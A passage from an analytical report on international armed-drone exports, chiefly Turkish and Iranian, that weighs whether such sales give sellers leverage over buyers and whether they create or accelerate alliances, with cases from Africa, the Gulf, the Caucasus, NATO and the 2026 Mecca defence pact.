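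Revenue is the easiest benefit to measure. Turkey's defence and aviation exports came to $11.2 billion in the twelve months to July 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey's defense exports reach record $5.79B in first 7 months of 2026* (2026). They made up 3.7% of Turkey's total exports in 2025, up from 1.7% in 2022, according to a Turkish official cited in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's defense, aviation exports cross $10B threshold in 2025*. Baykar relies heavily on foreign buyers, but on these figures its $2.2 billion was only about 0.8% of all Turkish exports.

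### Who sells to whom

The newest count of buyers is Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November. It lists 24 countries that have obtained their first armed surveillance drones from Turkey since the start of 2021, and eight more that have added Turkish models to drones they already had. Baykar alone reports contracts with 37 countries, 36 for the TB2 and 16 for the larger Akıncı, with some countries buying both. Its total is higher partly because it includes contracts that have not yet led to a delivery.

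Market shares are less reliable. Baykar says Turkey controls 65% of the world's drone export market, citing CNAS. In CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), 65% is Turkey's share of 69 armed-drone sales by Turkey, China and the United States from 2018 to 2023. The count leaves out Israel and Iran and gives a sale of two aircraft the same weight as a sale of sixty. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) also puts Turkey first, using CNAS data, but warns that figures vary across sources.

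The order is different in Africa. Small Wars Journal's *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026) summarises the magazine Military Africa's dataset of 1,959 armed and unarmed drones that 34 African states acquired from 21 supplier countries between 1980 and 2026. The table shows these figures beside the worldwide count of armed-drone transfers from JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales study finds*, a news report on the CNAS data.

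| Supplier | Armed-drone transfers worldwide, 1995–2023 | Drones acquired by African states, 1980–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47 | 291 |
| China | 34 | 587 |
| United States | 12 | 247 |
| Iran | 8 | not given |
| Israel | not given | 325 |

Turkey has made the most drone deals in Africa but supplied only 15% of the continent's drones, half as many as China. Its sales are spread thinly, with the 143 TB2s in the African data going to 11 countries, an average of 13 each. By contrast, Morocco alone took 176 of Israel's 325 drones. Most of the American drones are older purchases, with only 29 since 2020. More than half of African purchases date from 2020 or later, so most of these relationships are new. A government that falls out with one supplier can turn to many others.

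### Why governments buy Turkish drones

Chinese and Iranian drones cost even less than the TB2, so price, the usual explanation for its sales, does not fully explain them. Analysts told Crisis Group that those models are less precise and less suited to long flights, while the TB2 performs well at about a quarter of the $20 million price of an American Reaper. Morocco paid $70 million for 13 TB2s in 2021, or about $5.4 million each, according to Africa Defense Forum, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six, or nearly $16 million each, including weapons, maintenance and training.

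Turkey also delivers quickly. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in Nagorno-Karabakh that autumn, though Drone Wars UK thinks Turkish contractors may have flown them. Donelli (2022), in *UAVs and beyond*, writes that African governments also find Turkey easy to deal with because power in Ankara is so centralised that agreements go through fast, and because Türk Eximbank, a state bank, offers buyers low-interest loans. In 2024 Turkey announced a plan for Saudi Arabia to help finance African purchases.

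Turkish firms attract buyers partly by offering training. They station staff in the buyer's country for a year or more, and people in the industry told Crisis Group that Turkish companies share more technical knowledge than their competitors. The firms also benefit by learning how the aircraft behave in unfamiliar heat, humidity and terrain.

The most disputed reason countries buy Turkish drones is that Turkey attaches few political conditions. Western experts told Crisis Group that Turkey has a "no-questions-asked policy". Turkish officials reply that the defence and foreign ministries review each sale and that contracts forbid attacks on civilians. Mali, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia got drones from Turkey when Western governments were reluctant to arm them, which suggests that the written rules rarely stop a sale.

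### How a buyer comes to depend on the seller

Drone buyers depend on the maker long after delivery. Only Turkish companies produce the small guided munitions that fit some Turkish drones, and buyers also rely on Turkey for software upgrades and camera maintenance. Crews trained on one Turkish model can move to the next more easily than to a Chinese one. Crisis Group concludes that this dependence can give a supplier some leverage.

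A contract with Sudan's army shows how soon a buyer may need to return to the seller. Fox News cites a report by Sinan Ciddi of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute critical of Turkey's government, which describes a $120 million sale of six TB2s, three ground stations and 600 warheads. A TB2 carries up to four munitions, so 600 would be enough for only 25 fully loaded flights per aircraft before Sudan had to ask Turkey for more. The price works out to $20 million per aircraft, more than Croatia paid, perhaps because Sudan's government is at war and under sanctions and has fewer sellers to choose from.

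Turkey may have a more direct means of control. İsmail Demir, a former head of its defence procurement agency, has spoken of a "kill switch" in exported drones that would prevent their use against Turkey. There is no public record of Turkey using one.

Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe argue in a 2026 article, which India's World summarises, that exporters deliberately combine drones with later sales and cooperation agreements to deepen this dependence. But how much leverage the seller gains depends on how hard it would be for the buyer to switch suppliers. A government at war can't wait a year for new crews and munitions, while one at peace usually can.

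Using leverage also puts the seller's other sales at risk. Many governments choose Turkey because it does not tell them what to do. If it stopped munitions deliveries to force a policy change, other customers would have reason to look for a second supplier.

### Ethiopia and Egypt

Ethiopia is the clearest example of a buyer making a concession. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed visited Ankara in August 2021, while Tigrayan forces were advancing, and Turkey approved the sale of armed drones. Donelli reports that in exchange, besides paying for the drones, Ethiopia closed ten schools that belonged to the movement of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric whom Turkey blamed for a coup attempt in 2016. Ethiopia handed the schools to a Turkish state foundation.

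Ethiopia probably would not have done this in 2021 without the drones, so it counts as influence. But it was a small concession for a government in danger of losing its capital, and drones were not the only way to get it. Somalia closed its Gülen schools in 2016, when Turkey was giving it a great deal of aid but years before anyone reported Turkish drones there.

Selling drones to Ethiopia does not seem to have given Turkey influence over larger matters. Egypt, which was in a dispute with Ethiopia over a giant dam on the Blue Nile, complained about the sale just as Ankara was trying to repair relations with Cairo. There is no sign that Turkey used its position as supplier to soften Ethiopia's policy on the dam, which would have shown real influence.

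The sale did little harm to Turkey's relations with Egypt either. Egypt had objected to Turkish drones in Ethiopia, but the two governments continued their reconciliation, and in 2026 satellite images showed Turkish Akıncı drones at a remote airbase in southern Egypt. Drone Wars UK is unsure whether they belong to Egypt or to Sudan's army, which may be keeping them there for safety.

The most visible pressure in this case came from the United States. A Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey briefly suspended exports after American criticism of how Ethiopia was using its drones. Ethiopia could manage without Turkey for a while because it had other suppliers. The African data list 136 drones of 21 types in Ethiopia's forces, from China, Turkey, Iran, Russia and Serbia. In January 2026 Ethiopia displayed a Russian Orion, apparently the first that Russia had exported.

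### West Africa

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all expelled French forces and bought Turkish drones, but Niger bought its drones while French troops were still its partners. Its government signed the contract in November 2021 and received six TB2s in May 2022, and the coup that led to the French departure came in July 2023. Small Wars Journal calls the drones "a visible instrument of political realignment", which does not fit Niger's dates well. Turkey kept Niger as a customer after the coup, but the drones did not cause the change of regime.

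Eralp points out that all three governments moved closer to Russia while flying Turkish drones. Russia offered fighters to protect the new rulers, which mattered more to them than where their aircraft came from. If Turkey hoped to replace France as the leading outside power in the region, its drones did not achieve that.

Drone sales gained Turkey access. In November 2026, Mali's defence ministry and a Turkish company jointly held an arms fair in Bamako, the Malian capital (Yıldırım, 2026, *Türk şirketten 30'dan fazla ülkeye dron ihracatı başarısı*). The exhibitors included Skydagger, which has sold its small attack drones to more than 30 countries. Donelli expected Turkey to ask Niger for the use of Madama, a former French base near the Libyan border. Four years after that prediction, Niger's armed forces have Turkish drones, but Turkey has no known base at Madama.

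In 2021 Turkey wanted to renew its energy agreement with Nigeria because many of Turkey's supply contracts were due to expire the next year, and it was willing to sell drones in return. Donelli also reports that Zamfara, a Nigerian state with gold mines and a serious bandit problem, discussed mining concessions in exchange for armed drones. Such deals can benefit the seller, but Nigeria wanted to sell gas in any case, so the drones probably affected the terms of the energy agreement more than Nigeria's decision to renew it.

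Turkey had also been building its position in Africa long before it had drones to sell, so it was offering them to governments that already knew it well. It declared 2005 its Year of Africa. It now has 44 embassies there, up from 12 in 2002, according to Fox News, and its trade with the continent grew from $5.4 billion in 2003 to $41 billion in 2024.

### The Gulf states

Turkey's relations with Saudi Arabia and the UAE suffered after 2017, when the two countries blockaded Qatar and Turkey took Qatar's side. Qatar ordered six TB2s in March 2018. The blockade ended in 2021 and relations recovered. The UAE then ordered 60 TB2s and 60 Akıncıs, and Saudi Arabia ordered 60 TB2s as well as its Akıncıs, according to an IISS table. Deliveries may be well below these totals. Drone Wars UK records 20 TB2s reaching the UAE by September 2022 and at least two Akıncıs by January 2025.

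IISS calls drones an important part of the reconciliation. But the large purchases came after the blockade ended, so they probably strengthened a decision to reconcile that the governments had already made. Saudi Arabia and the UAE also had military reasons to buy, because their Chinese drones had disappointed them.

Free China Post's *Drone diplomacy* (2023), citing Al-Monitor, claims that the drones gave Turkey enough leverage to make the UAE restrict the social media access of a Turkish mafia boss turned whistleblower who lived in Dubai. But the UAE was courting Turkey's government and may have done this simply to please it, so the restriction is hard to attribute to any single cause.

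Sudan is a better test because the UAE has armed the paramilitary RSF there, while Turkey has armed the army it is fighting. The UAE's purchase of Turkish drones did not lead either government to drop its side. The UAE is also a rich customer that can buy from many sellers, and Turkey needed the business during an economic slump. If either government had leverage in this relationship, it was more likely the UAE.

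### Both sides of a war

Turkish companies may have armed both sides in Sudan. Fox News describes multiple reports that they sold drones to the army and to the RSF, though the company that reportedly supplied the RSF has denied it. The evidence for sales to the army is stronger. Drone Wars UK thinks Turkey probably sent the army Akıncıs directly in late 2024. It doubts an earlier account, which Schwartz and colleagues repeat, that Egypt supplied the army with TB2s.

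If the reports are true, Turkey may be putting profit ahead of policy, or a private firm may have made the RSF sale without the government's approval. Neither explanation suggests that the government is using drones to steer the war. Sudan's war has gone on for more than three years without any sign that Turkey has threatened to cut off whichever side refused to negotiate, as a supplier to both could in principle do.

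Libya presents a similar puzzle. In April 2026 Turkish drones appeared at an airbase of the Libyan National Army, the force under Khalifa Haftar that Turkey had helped defeat outside Tripoli six years earlier. In August satellite images showed two Akıncıs at Al-Khadim in eastern Libya. Contractors probably fly them, since Haftar's army is not known to have the skills. If Turkey approved the drones' transfer, it is now helping its former opponent. If another customer moved them there without Turkey's permission, its resale rules have failed.

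### What sales cost the seller

Governments have killed many civilians with armed drones, and some of these drones were Turkish. Human Rights Watch documented civilian casualties from Burkina Faso's strikes with Bayraktar drones in January 2024. A drone strike by Niger's army on a crowded market killed 17 civilians in January 2026. A Nigerian drone killed at least 85 people at a religious gathering in December 2023. Some reports said it was Turkish, but Nigeria also flies Chinese models and nobody has confirmed the type.

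Ahmed Abouyoussef, a researcher quoted by Africa Defense Forum, warns that Turkey's rivals could use such incidents to justify limits on its drone industry. So far the damage has been small. Crisis Group counted 26 states with Turkish drones in December 2023, and Baykar now lists contracts with 37 countries, including Poland, Romania and Croatia. Eralp expects the pressure to grow as Turkey sells more to Europe, where buyers and parliaments ask more about a supplier's other customers.

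Selling drones to one government can also lose the seller another customer. Serbia planned to buy TB2s until Turkey delivered some to Kosovo, the former Serbian province whose independence Serbia does not recognise. Serbia's relations with Turkey improved within months, but it did not revive the plan. In September 2026 Serbia opened a factory to assemble Israeli drones.

Turkey has also armed several pairs of hostile neighbours. Morocco received TB2s in 2021. Algeria soon accused it of killing three people in an air strike, and ordered Turkish Aksungurs in 2022. Niger and Chad both fly Turkish drones, and Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on its territory in October 2026, which Chad denied. These rivalries bring Turkey orders from both sides, but it cannot support one customer without offending the other.

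In April, during the 2026 war, Iran complained to the UN Security Council that the UAE had used Turkish-made Akıncı drones to attack the island of Qeshm. Turkey, which borders Iran, had no say in the target. It would answer that a seller does not control what a customer does, as it did when Russia complained about TB2s in Ukraine in 2021. That answer has kept Turkey out of trouble with Moscow, but by giving it Turkey in effect admits that the sale gave it little influence over the buyer.

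### What Iran gives and gets back

Nearly all of Turkey's customers are governments that pay for finished aircraft. CNAS lists the governments of Russia and Tajikistan among the recipients of Iranian one-way drones, along with armed groups such as Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Iran has often supplied the means to make drones as well.

Armed groups have been willing to fight Iran's enemies, which Turkey's customers rarely offer to do for Turkey. Iraqi militias and the Houthis both joined the 2026 war. Iran also gained deniability, as it did over the 2019 attack on Abqaiq. But these groups had their own quarrels with Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The drones let them do more of what they already wanted to do, so it is hard to say how much Iran changed their conduct.

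The Houthis have become less dependent on Iran. According to IISS, they can reportedly make the structural parts of their Sammad drones themselves and buy mostly Chinese commercial components through their own networks. An Iranian threat to stop shipments would therefore carry less weight than it once did, although the Houthis still need Iran for more advanced weapons.

Russia paid Iran in cash for its drones. The leaked price of about $193,000 per drone for an order of 6,000 would make that order worth nearly $1.2 billion, about half of Baykar's exports in 2025. Besides one-way drones, Iran sent Russia armed surveillance drones: six Mohajer-6s and 12 Shaheds of other types, according to a press report cited by Drone Wars UK. Iran also learned how its designs performed against modern air defences. Free China Post judged in 2023 that closer ties with Russia outweighed the new sanctions that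 followed.

Iran lost most of its leverage over Russia by including the know-how to build the Shahed-136 in their drone deal. Once Russia had its own factory, it no longer needed Iranian drones and began to improve the design without Iran. By 2026, when Iran needed help, Russia reportedly supplied satellite images for Iranian strikes but left the fighting to Iran and its allied militias.

Russia may also have sent drones back to Iran. If the wreck reportedly found in the UAE in March 2026 was a Russian-built Geran-2, Iran had received a better version of its own weapon. A Russian production line beyond the reach of American and Israeli bombers could be worth more to Iran than the original payment. But one wreck does not show that deliveries were regular, and the drone could have been a sample for Iranian engineers to study. Russia also had its own reasons to make the war expensive for the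 United States, so even regular deliveries would not prove that Iran had influence in Moscow.

### More sellers, less leverage

CNAS (2022) argued that Iran and Turkey were displacing traditional arms suppliers and using drones to extend their influence. ECFR's *Turkey's drone diplomacy* went further and claimed that Turkish drones can stop partners from looking for new allies. Both arguments were more persuasive when Turkey had fewer competitors. Buyers' behaviour since then suggests that many want several suppliers at once.

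Gulf governments have the widest choice of drone suppliers. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) reports that the war has increased demand for Chinese drones, which are quick to obtain and come with few restrictions. *Drone diplomacy* (Beznosiuk and Dixon, 2026) describes how Ukraine is also building security ties in the Gulf. Washington has relaxed its drone export rules. In May 2025 Qatar agreed to buy eight large American drones for almost $2 billion. That is about $250 million each with everything included, roughly sixteen times Croatia's price per TB2.

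Qatar could have bought far more drones for that money. IISS suggests that some governments may buy American partly to win favour with the US administration. Such buyers are trying to influence the seller, and the high price is part of the attraction.

The UAE is reducing its dependence on Turkey by another route. In May 2026 Baykar agreed to help fit an Emirati guided bomb to the Akıncı (Binnie, 2026, *Baykar, Edge to integrate Al Tariq guided bomb with Akinci UAV*). With its own bombs, the UAE would not have to ask Turkey for munitions in a war. Baykar and the Emirati company EDGE will also offer each other's products to their customers. This may bring Baykar more orders, but it also helps EDGE offer its much cheaper Jeer to buyers who now go to Turkey.

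Buyers of cheaper weapons can switch suppliers even more easily than TB2 buyers can. Skydagger's FPV drones fly up to 10 km and its catapult-launched model up to 70 km. Buyers use them up quickly and have to order again, but many countries make similar ones, and a pilot can change models without a year of training.

Sellers have responded by offering buyers a share of production. Baykar is setting up a plant in Morocco and building Akıncıs with Saudi Arabia, and in May 2026 Turkey announced a contract to make Anka drones in Kazakhstan. A joint factory ties two arms industries together for years, but the buyer also learns to make drones without the seller, as Russia did through its deal with Iran. Turkey has the most leverage over poor governments at war that got their first armed drones from Baykar and cannot build their own, such as those of Burkina Faso and Mali, but these customers also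 have the least to give in return.

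## Whether drones change alliances

Turkey's most dependent drone customers, such as Mali and Burkina Faso, could add little to its security even as allies. The other half of the fifth premise, that drones bring new alignments, therefore has to be tested on stronger states.

An alliance requires a formal promise of help, which can pull a government into someone else's war. Many governments avoid making that promise and settle for a looser alignment built on arms deals, exercises and shared intelligence. Others hedge by keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on any one of them. A government can also combine these policies. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual-defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan while American forces were still on its soil, and it kept diplomatic relations with Iran despite the Iranian attacks.

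### Three ways drones could matter

Drones might give a government a reason to ally with the country that makes them, since only that country can send new aircraft, munitions and crews in a long war.

Drones might also frighten a country's neighbours into joining forces. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states ally mainly against threats, and that a state looks more threatening if it is powerful, close, well supplied with offensive weapons and apparently hostile. A country can add offensive weapons faster by buying or building cheap long-range drones than by expanding its air force.

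Drones might instead loosen alliances by giving a state air power that it used to get from an ally, so that it could manage without a protector.

Alliances usually have several causes, so the removal test works only roughly here. Drones caused a change in an alliance if the change would not have happened without them. They sped it up if it would otherwise have happened later or in a weaker form, and only accompanied it if it would have happened at much the same time anyway.

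### Azerbaijan and the Shusha Declaration

On 15 June 2021, seven months after the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, Erdoğan and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, signed a declaration in Shusha, the city whose capture had decided the war. The two countries agreed to consult and give each other the necessary assistance, in line with the UN Charter, if another state threatens or attacks either of them. They also agreed to hold joint meetings of their national security councils and to cooperate in arms production. This is an alliance, though neither side promised to send troops.

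Turkey and Azerbaijan had exchanged a similar promise in a 2010 treaty, ten years before Azerbaijan flew its first TB2, so Turkey's drones do not explain the alliance, despite its date. Turkey had closed its border with Armenia in 1993, during the first Nagorno-Karabakh war, and had trained Azerbaijani officers for decades. The two peoples speak closely related languages, and their leaders like to call them one nation in two states.

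Azerbaijan used Israeli drones as well as Turkish TB2s in 2020, and Israel had been selling it arms and buying its oil for years. Yet Israel and Azerbaijan have no mutual-defence agreement like the one between Turkey and Azerbaijan, so excellent drones alone are not enough to win an ally.

The drones sped up an alliance that already existed. Azerbaijan could hardly have won the war as it did without them, and Turkey's part in the war made the promise of 2010 believable. Without the victory there would have been no ceremony in Shusha, and probably no new declaration for some years.

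Azerbaijan continued to hedge. In February 2022, two days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Aliyev went to Moscow and signed a declaration of allied cooperation with Vladimir Putin. The promise in the Shusha Declaration has not led Turkey into a war. Turkey stayed out of the fighting when a drone attack hit the airport in Nakhchivan, close to the Turkish border, in March 2026.

The war changed Armenia's alignments more than Azerbaijan's. Armenia belonged to a Russian-led alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, but Russia did not fight for it in 2020, when the battles took place outside Armenia's recognised borders, or in September 2022, when Azerbaijan attacked Armenia itself. Armenia has since bought weapons from India and France, and in 2024 it froze its membership of the alliance. It turned away from Russia because Russia had not defended it. Drones contributed to the defeat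 of 2020, but at most they sped up this shift.

### Turkey inside NATO

Drones first affected Turkey's place in NATO by making it less dependent on its allies. The United States would not sell Turkey armed drones to use against the PKK, so Turkey built its own. In October 2020 Canada stopped exporting the TB2's cameras because Azerbaijan was using them in Nagorno-Karabakh. Baykar switched to a camera from the Turkish company Aselsan. The embargo was inconvenient but did not ground the drones.

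Turkey still depends on its allies for fighter jets. The United States removed it from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying S-400 air-defence missiles from Russia, and Turkey spent the next few years looking for other Western aircraft. In October 2025, with its TB2 and Akıncı drones in service and the Kızılelma in testing, it agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain for about £8 billion. It probably would not have agreed to pay that much if its generals thought drones could do the same job. Turkey also relies on NATO for nuclear deterrence, which drones do not provide.

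Turkey's vote in NATO has also been a better means of pressure on its allies than its drones. Turkey held up Sweden's application to join NATO for some twenty months. Within days of Turkey's ratification in January 2024, the US government approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey and Canada eased its restrictions on drone cameras. The vote obtained both concessions, which supplying TB2s to Ukraine and Poland throughout those months had not.

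Sales to Ukraine helped Turkey hedge. Three weeks before the Russian invasion, the two governments agreed to build Turkish drones in Ukraine. Once the war began, Turkey closed the straits into the Black Sea to the warships of both sides. It refused to join Western sanctions and kept buying Russian gas. It also helped broker the July 2022 agreement that let Ukraine export grain by sea. Because the drones came from a private company, Ankara could show support for Kyiv while telling Moscow that the sales were business. But Turkey was already dealing with both sides when it bought the S-400s, so the drones did not cause its hedging.

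Poland was the first NATO member to buy the TB2, and Romania and Croatia followed. All three were already Turkey's NATO allies, so the orders could not create an alliance, but they made Turkey a supplier to other members after it had mostly been a customer. Poland still gets its F-35s and Patriots from the United States, and a government is more likely to adjust its policy for those than for 24 TB2s.

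### What the Mecca agreement commits its members to

The Mecca Joint Defence Agreement, which Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed on 7 August 2026, is the best candidate for an alliance that drones produced. According to the joint statement in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye, Pakistan, S Arabia create defense pact in historic move*, an armed attack on any of the three "shall be regarded as an attack against them all". A day later, a Turkish minister called this promise technically the same as NATO's Article 5 (Al-Monitor, *Turkey, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia defence pact technically same as NATO's Article 5*, 2026).

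The comparison is fair, partly because Article 5 is weaker than many people suppose. It leaves each NATO member to take the action it "deems necessary". Under the Mecca agreement, the members first assess what help the victim needs and what the others can spare. Turkey's government told parliament in a memorandum that the promise is not automatic and that each country decides under its own constitution, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament approves defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan*. A more strongly worded clause commits the members to use all necessary means to remove any threat to a member's territory, sovereignty or recognised borders, according to the Turkish news report *İşte Mekke Ortak Savunma Anlaşması'nın maddeleri* (2026). The members would still have to agree on which means are necessary.

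The agreement creates more formal institutions than most Middle Eastern pacts have had. A committee of foreign ministers, defence ministers and military chiefs meets twice a year. A secretariat in Saudi Arabia will be led by a secretary-general serving a three-year term, with Pakistan filling the post first. New members need the consent of all three founders, and no member may leave for the first ten years. According to *The Saudi-Turkish-Pakistani Mecca Agreement* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, Egypt and Qatar are the most likely to join, though Egypt's close ties with the UAE may hold it back.

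In the plans for a defence pact between Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, drones appear mainly in the military and industrial sections. Turkey's defence ministry announced joint exercises on land, at sea and in the air, some with air defences and uncrewed systems, according to Gulf Times' *Turkiye lays out plans for defence pact with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* (2026). The three countries also plan to develop and produce weapons together, giving priority to uncrewed and autonomous systems, electronic warfare and artificial intelligence. They will supply one another with ammunition, fuel and spare parts in war and peace, as far as stocks allow, which could make it safer to rely on Turkish munitions in a war.

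Saudi Arabia and Pakistan had ratified the agreement by 23 October. Turkey's parliament approved it in early November by 279 votes to 119, despite objections that it could drag the country into regional wars. Erdoğan's signature completed Turkey's ratification on 27 November, according to Al-Monitor's *Erdogan completes Turkey's ratification of Mecca defence pact* (2026). The agreement takes effect only once the last member deposits its ratification with the secretariat, which the members were still setting up on 27 November.

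The Houthis stepped up their attacks on Saudi Arabia in early October, before the promise was legally binding. On 5 October ministers and military chiefs from the three countries held an emergency meeting in Riyadh and agreed to prepare forces for rapid deployment to the kingdom, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey, Pakistan to deploy forces to Saudi Arabia amid Houthi attacks* (2026). But on 23 October Turkey's defence minister, Yaşar Güler, said, "We absolutely do not foresee entering into any conflict with the Houthis." According to Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s parliament ratifies Mecca pact in boost to Saudi Arabia* (2026), Turkish help is likely to consist of training, advice and equipment, and sending soldiers would require another vote in parliament. The committee met again in Islamabad in late November and promised to speed up its support, according to Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan, Saudi Arabia,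 Türkiye vow to strengthen defence cooperation* (2026).

This record fits the more sceptical forecasts. Chu Hai College's *Mecca Joint Defence Agreement* points out that Saudi Arabia already had mutual-defence arrangements with its Gulf neighbours (from 2000) and Pakistan (from 2025), and that neither had brought an automatic collective response. New Lines Magazine's *Fearing Iran, Saudi Arabia Looks To Draw Turkey and Nuclear-Armed Pakistan Closer* (2026) called the agreement more serious than many people thought, at least for some months, but unlikely to become a lasting alliance like NATO. An attack on Saudi Arabia has so far obliged Turkey to hold meetings and offer equipment, which has some value to Riyadh but which Turkey could have done without a treaty.

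### Why the three countries signed

Four causes could explain the agreement, and each leaves something out.

| Cause | Explains | Does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about American protection | Why Saudi Arabia wanted more partners | Why it chose Turkey and Pakistan |
| The Iran war | Why the three signed in August 2026 | Why Saudi Arabia and Pakistan already had a pact |
| Pakistan's nuclear weapons | Why Pakistan's promise might deter a large attack | Why Saudi Arabia also wanted Turkey |
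| Turkish drones and other arms | Why the members plan to make weapons together | Why they promised to defend each other |

Gulf governments had doubts about the United States before the war. Washington did not strike Iran after the attack on Abqaiq in 2019. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the region. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed their defence pact eight days later (Cheema and Hage Ali, 2026, *The Mecca Agreement Unpacked*). Governments rarely negotiate a defence treaty that quickly, so the raid probably hastened a pact already under discussion. Israel used crewed aircraft in the raid, which shows that Gulf governments can look for new allies without any prompting from drones.

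The war of 2026 made the doubts much worse. Cheema and Hage Ali cite Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz and the damage that Iranian missiles and drones did to American bases in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. Many people in the Gulf began to see the bases as a liability that attracted attacks without stopping them. Turkey and Pakistan saw a chance to take over part of the American role and to expand their arms industries with Saudi money.

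Saudi Arabia has not replaced the United States as an ally, though. Dzulhisham, in *A New Alliance in the Middle East?*, writes that no other state can or will match America's military commitments, and describes the agreement as an addition to them. Burcu Ozcelik of RUSI told the Financial Times that the agreement also suited Washington, which wants its partners in the region to carry more of the burden (quoted in RUSI's *Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Pakistan sign defence pact in Mecca*, 2026). The agreement is formally an alliance, but for Saudi Arabia it is also a hedge against American unreliability.

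Pakistan's nuclear weapons give the agreement much of its prestige, but how much they add to its force is uncertain. Nobody has published a promise to use them for Saudi Arabia, and according to ICPS's *The Saudi-Turkey-Pakistan Trilateral Security Partnership*, Pakistani officials maintain that the 2025 pact provides no nuclear umbrella. The weapons may still deter some attacks, because an enemy can't be sure Pakistan wouldn't use them. But Iran attacked Saudi Arabia in March 2026, almost six months after the kingdom became Pakistan's formal ally, and a threat to answer an attack on a refinery with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. Saudi Arabia already had whatever protection Pakistan's weapons offer, so they cannot be the reason it signed a second agreement that included Turkey.

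Turkish arms are part of that reason. Dzulhisham makes the best case for them. American law requires Washington to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbours, which limits what it can sell to Riyadh, while Turkish firms are willing to share technology and produce in Saudi Arabia. The kingdom wants to make half of its defence equipment at home by 2030. Turkey's drone industry is also still advancing, and in April 2026 Baykar tested drones that fly as an autonomous swarm and use AI to keep working under jamming. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Mecca Defence Pact and the Making of a New Middle East* predicts that Turkey will contribute technology, Saudi Arabia capital and Pakistan production capacity, and that this cooperation will matter more than the defence clause, which the members may never carry out.

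But Saudi Arabia did not need a treaty to get Turkish drones, since it had signed its Akıncı contract three years earlier. The UAE has also ordered large numbers of TB2s and Akıncıs from the same company, but it has stayed outside the agreement that made Saudi Arabia Turkey's ally. PISM counts the UAE among the losers, as Saudi Arabia's rival and Israel's most important Arab partner.

Iran's drones were a stronger influence than Turkey's, because they made up most of the attacks on Saudi Arabia at the start of the war. This fits Walt's argument that states unite against threats. But Iran's missiles and its closure of Hormuz would have alarmed Riyadh even without the drones. The threat also doesn't explain which partners each victim turned to, since the UAE was hit by far more drones than Saudi Arabia and did not join.

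The three countries had discussed a pact for years, and the war led them to sign sooner, according to Hürriyet Daily News. PISM also thinks they mostly formalised existing cooperation. Turkey and Pakistan had been formal allies before, in the Baghdad Pact of 1955. Iranian drones and missiles therefore sped up the Mecca agreement. Turkish drones accompanied it and gave it much of its industrial content.

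The agreement may in turn push other states together. Dzulhisham reports a widespread view that Israel, the UAE and India could draw closer. On 18 August, eleven days after the signing, Israel struck an airbase in Syria, and its prime minister warned that Israel would not tolerate Turkish forces moving south. Israel's complaint was about Turkish bases in Syria and had little to do with drones. Iran, which seemed the agreement's most obvious target, welcomed it as a move away from American protection.

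### The Gulf states and Ukraine

Drones had a much clearer effect on relations between the Gulf states and Ukraine. Until 2026 the Gulf monarchies stayed neutral in Ukraine's war and traded with Russia. They had little reason to see Ukraine as a source of security, since it was itself seeking weapons from other countries.

Iran's attacks changed that within two weeks. American officials asked Kyiv for help against Iranian drones, and on 8 March President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine would send military experts to the Gulf. The next day he sent his chief negotiator, Rustem Umerov, to discuss selling interceptor drones. By 18 March about 200 Ukrainian specialists were helping to coordinate air defences in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and some reportedly worked with American personnel to protect bases in Jordan. That month, Gulf governments agreed with Kyiv on help against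 drones, and Ukraine offered joint production to the United States and European countries.

The specialists brought practical knowledge that did not come with the Gulf's expensive equipment. Ukrainian officers said they had found crews firing as many as eight Patriots at one target, sometimes a cheap drone, whereas Ukraine normally uses two against a ballistic missile. They also said air-defence batteries stood in the open and never moved, which made them easy targets for a weapon that flies to fixed coordinates. Correcting such mistakes costs very little. A country can buy interceptor drones from several sellers, but in March 2026 only Ukraine had spent more than three years stopping Shaheds every week.

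Drones caused this change. If Iran had attacked with ballistic missiles alone, the Gulf states would have had no reason to call Kyiv, which was itself short of weapons against such missiles. Iran earned money from its drone exports, but Ukraine learned to stop Shaheds only after Iran had supplied them to Russia. Iran's Gulf neighbours then bought that expertise and gained a new security partner.

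Ukraine's relationship with the Gulf states is an alignment rather than an alliance, since neither side has publicly promised to fight for the other and the Gulf states have not broken with Moscow. Zelenskyy said that countries asking for Ukraine's help should keep helping it defend itself. Ukraine may have wanted Patriot interceptors most, but the Gulf states were firing theirs at Iran's missiles. Cooperation also carried risks. On 28 March, Iran's military claimed to have destroyed a depot of Ukrainian anti-drone equipment in the UAE, but Kyiv denied it.

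How long the ties last depends on how quickly the Gulf states find cheap defences elsewhere or build their own. Ukraine's advantage is that Russia keeps attacking it with new drones, such as the jet-powered Shaheds, so its crews face each improvement first. If the war ends, that advantage will fade within a few years.

### Iran's partners

Iran had closer ties with Russia and China than the Gulf states had with Ukraine, but those ties brought it less protection than the Gulf states got from their old ally, the United States. In January 2025 Iran and Russia signed a strategic partnership treaty in which each promised not to help an aggressor against the other, but neither promised to defend the other. Iran's 25-year cooperation agreement with China, from 2021, is mainly about trade and investment. China bought most of Iran's oil exports, and Chinese firms made many of the commercial parts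 in Iranian drones.

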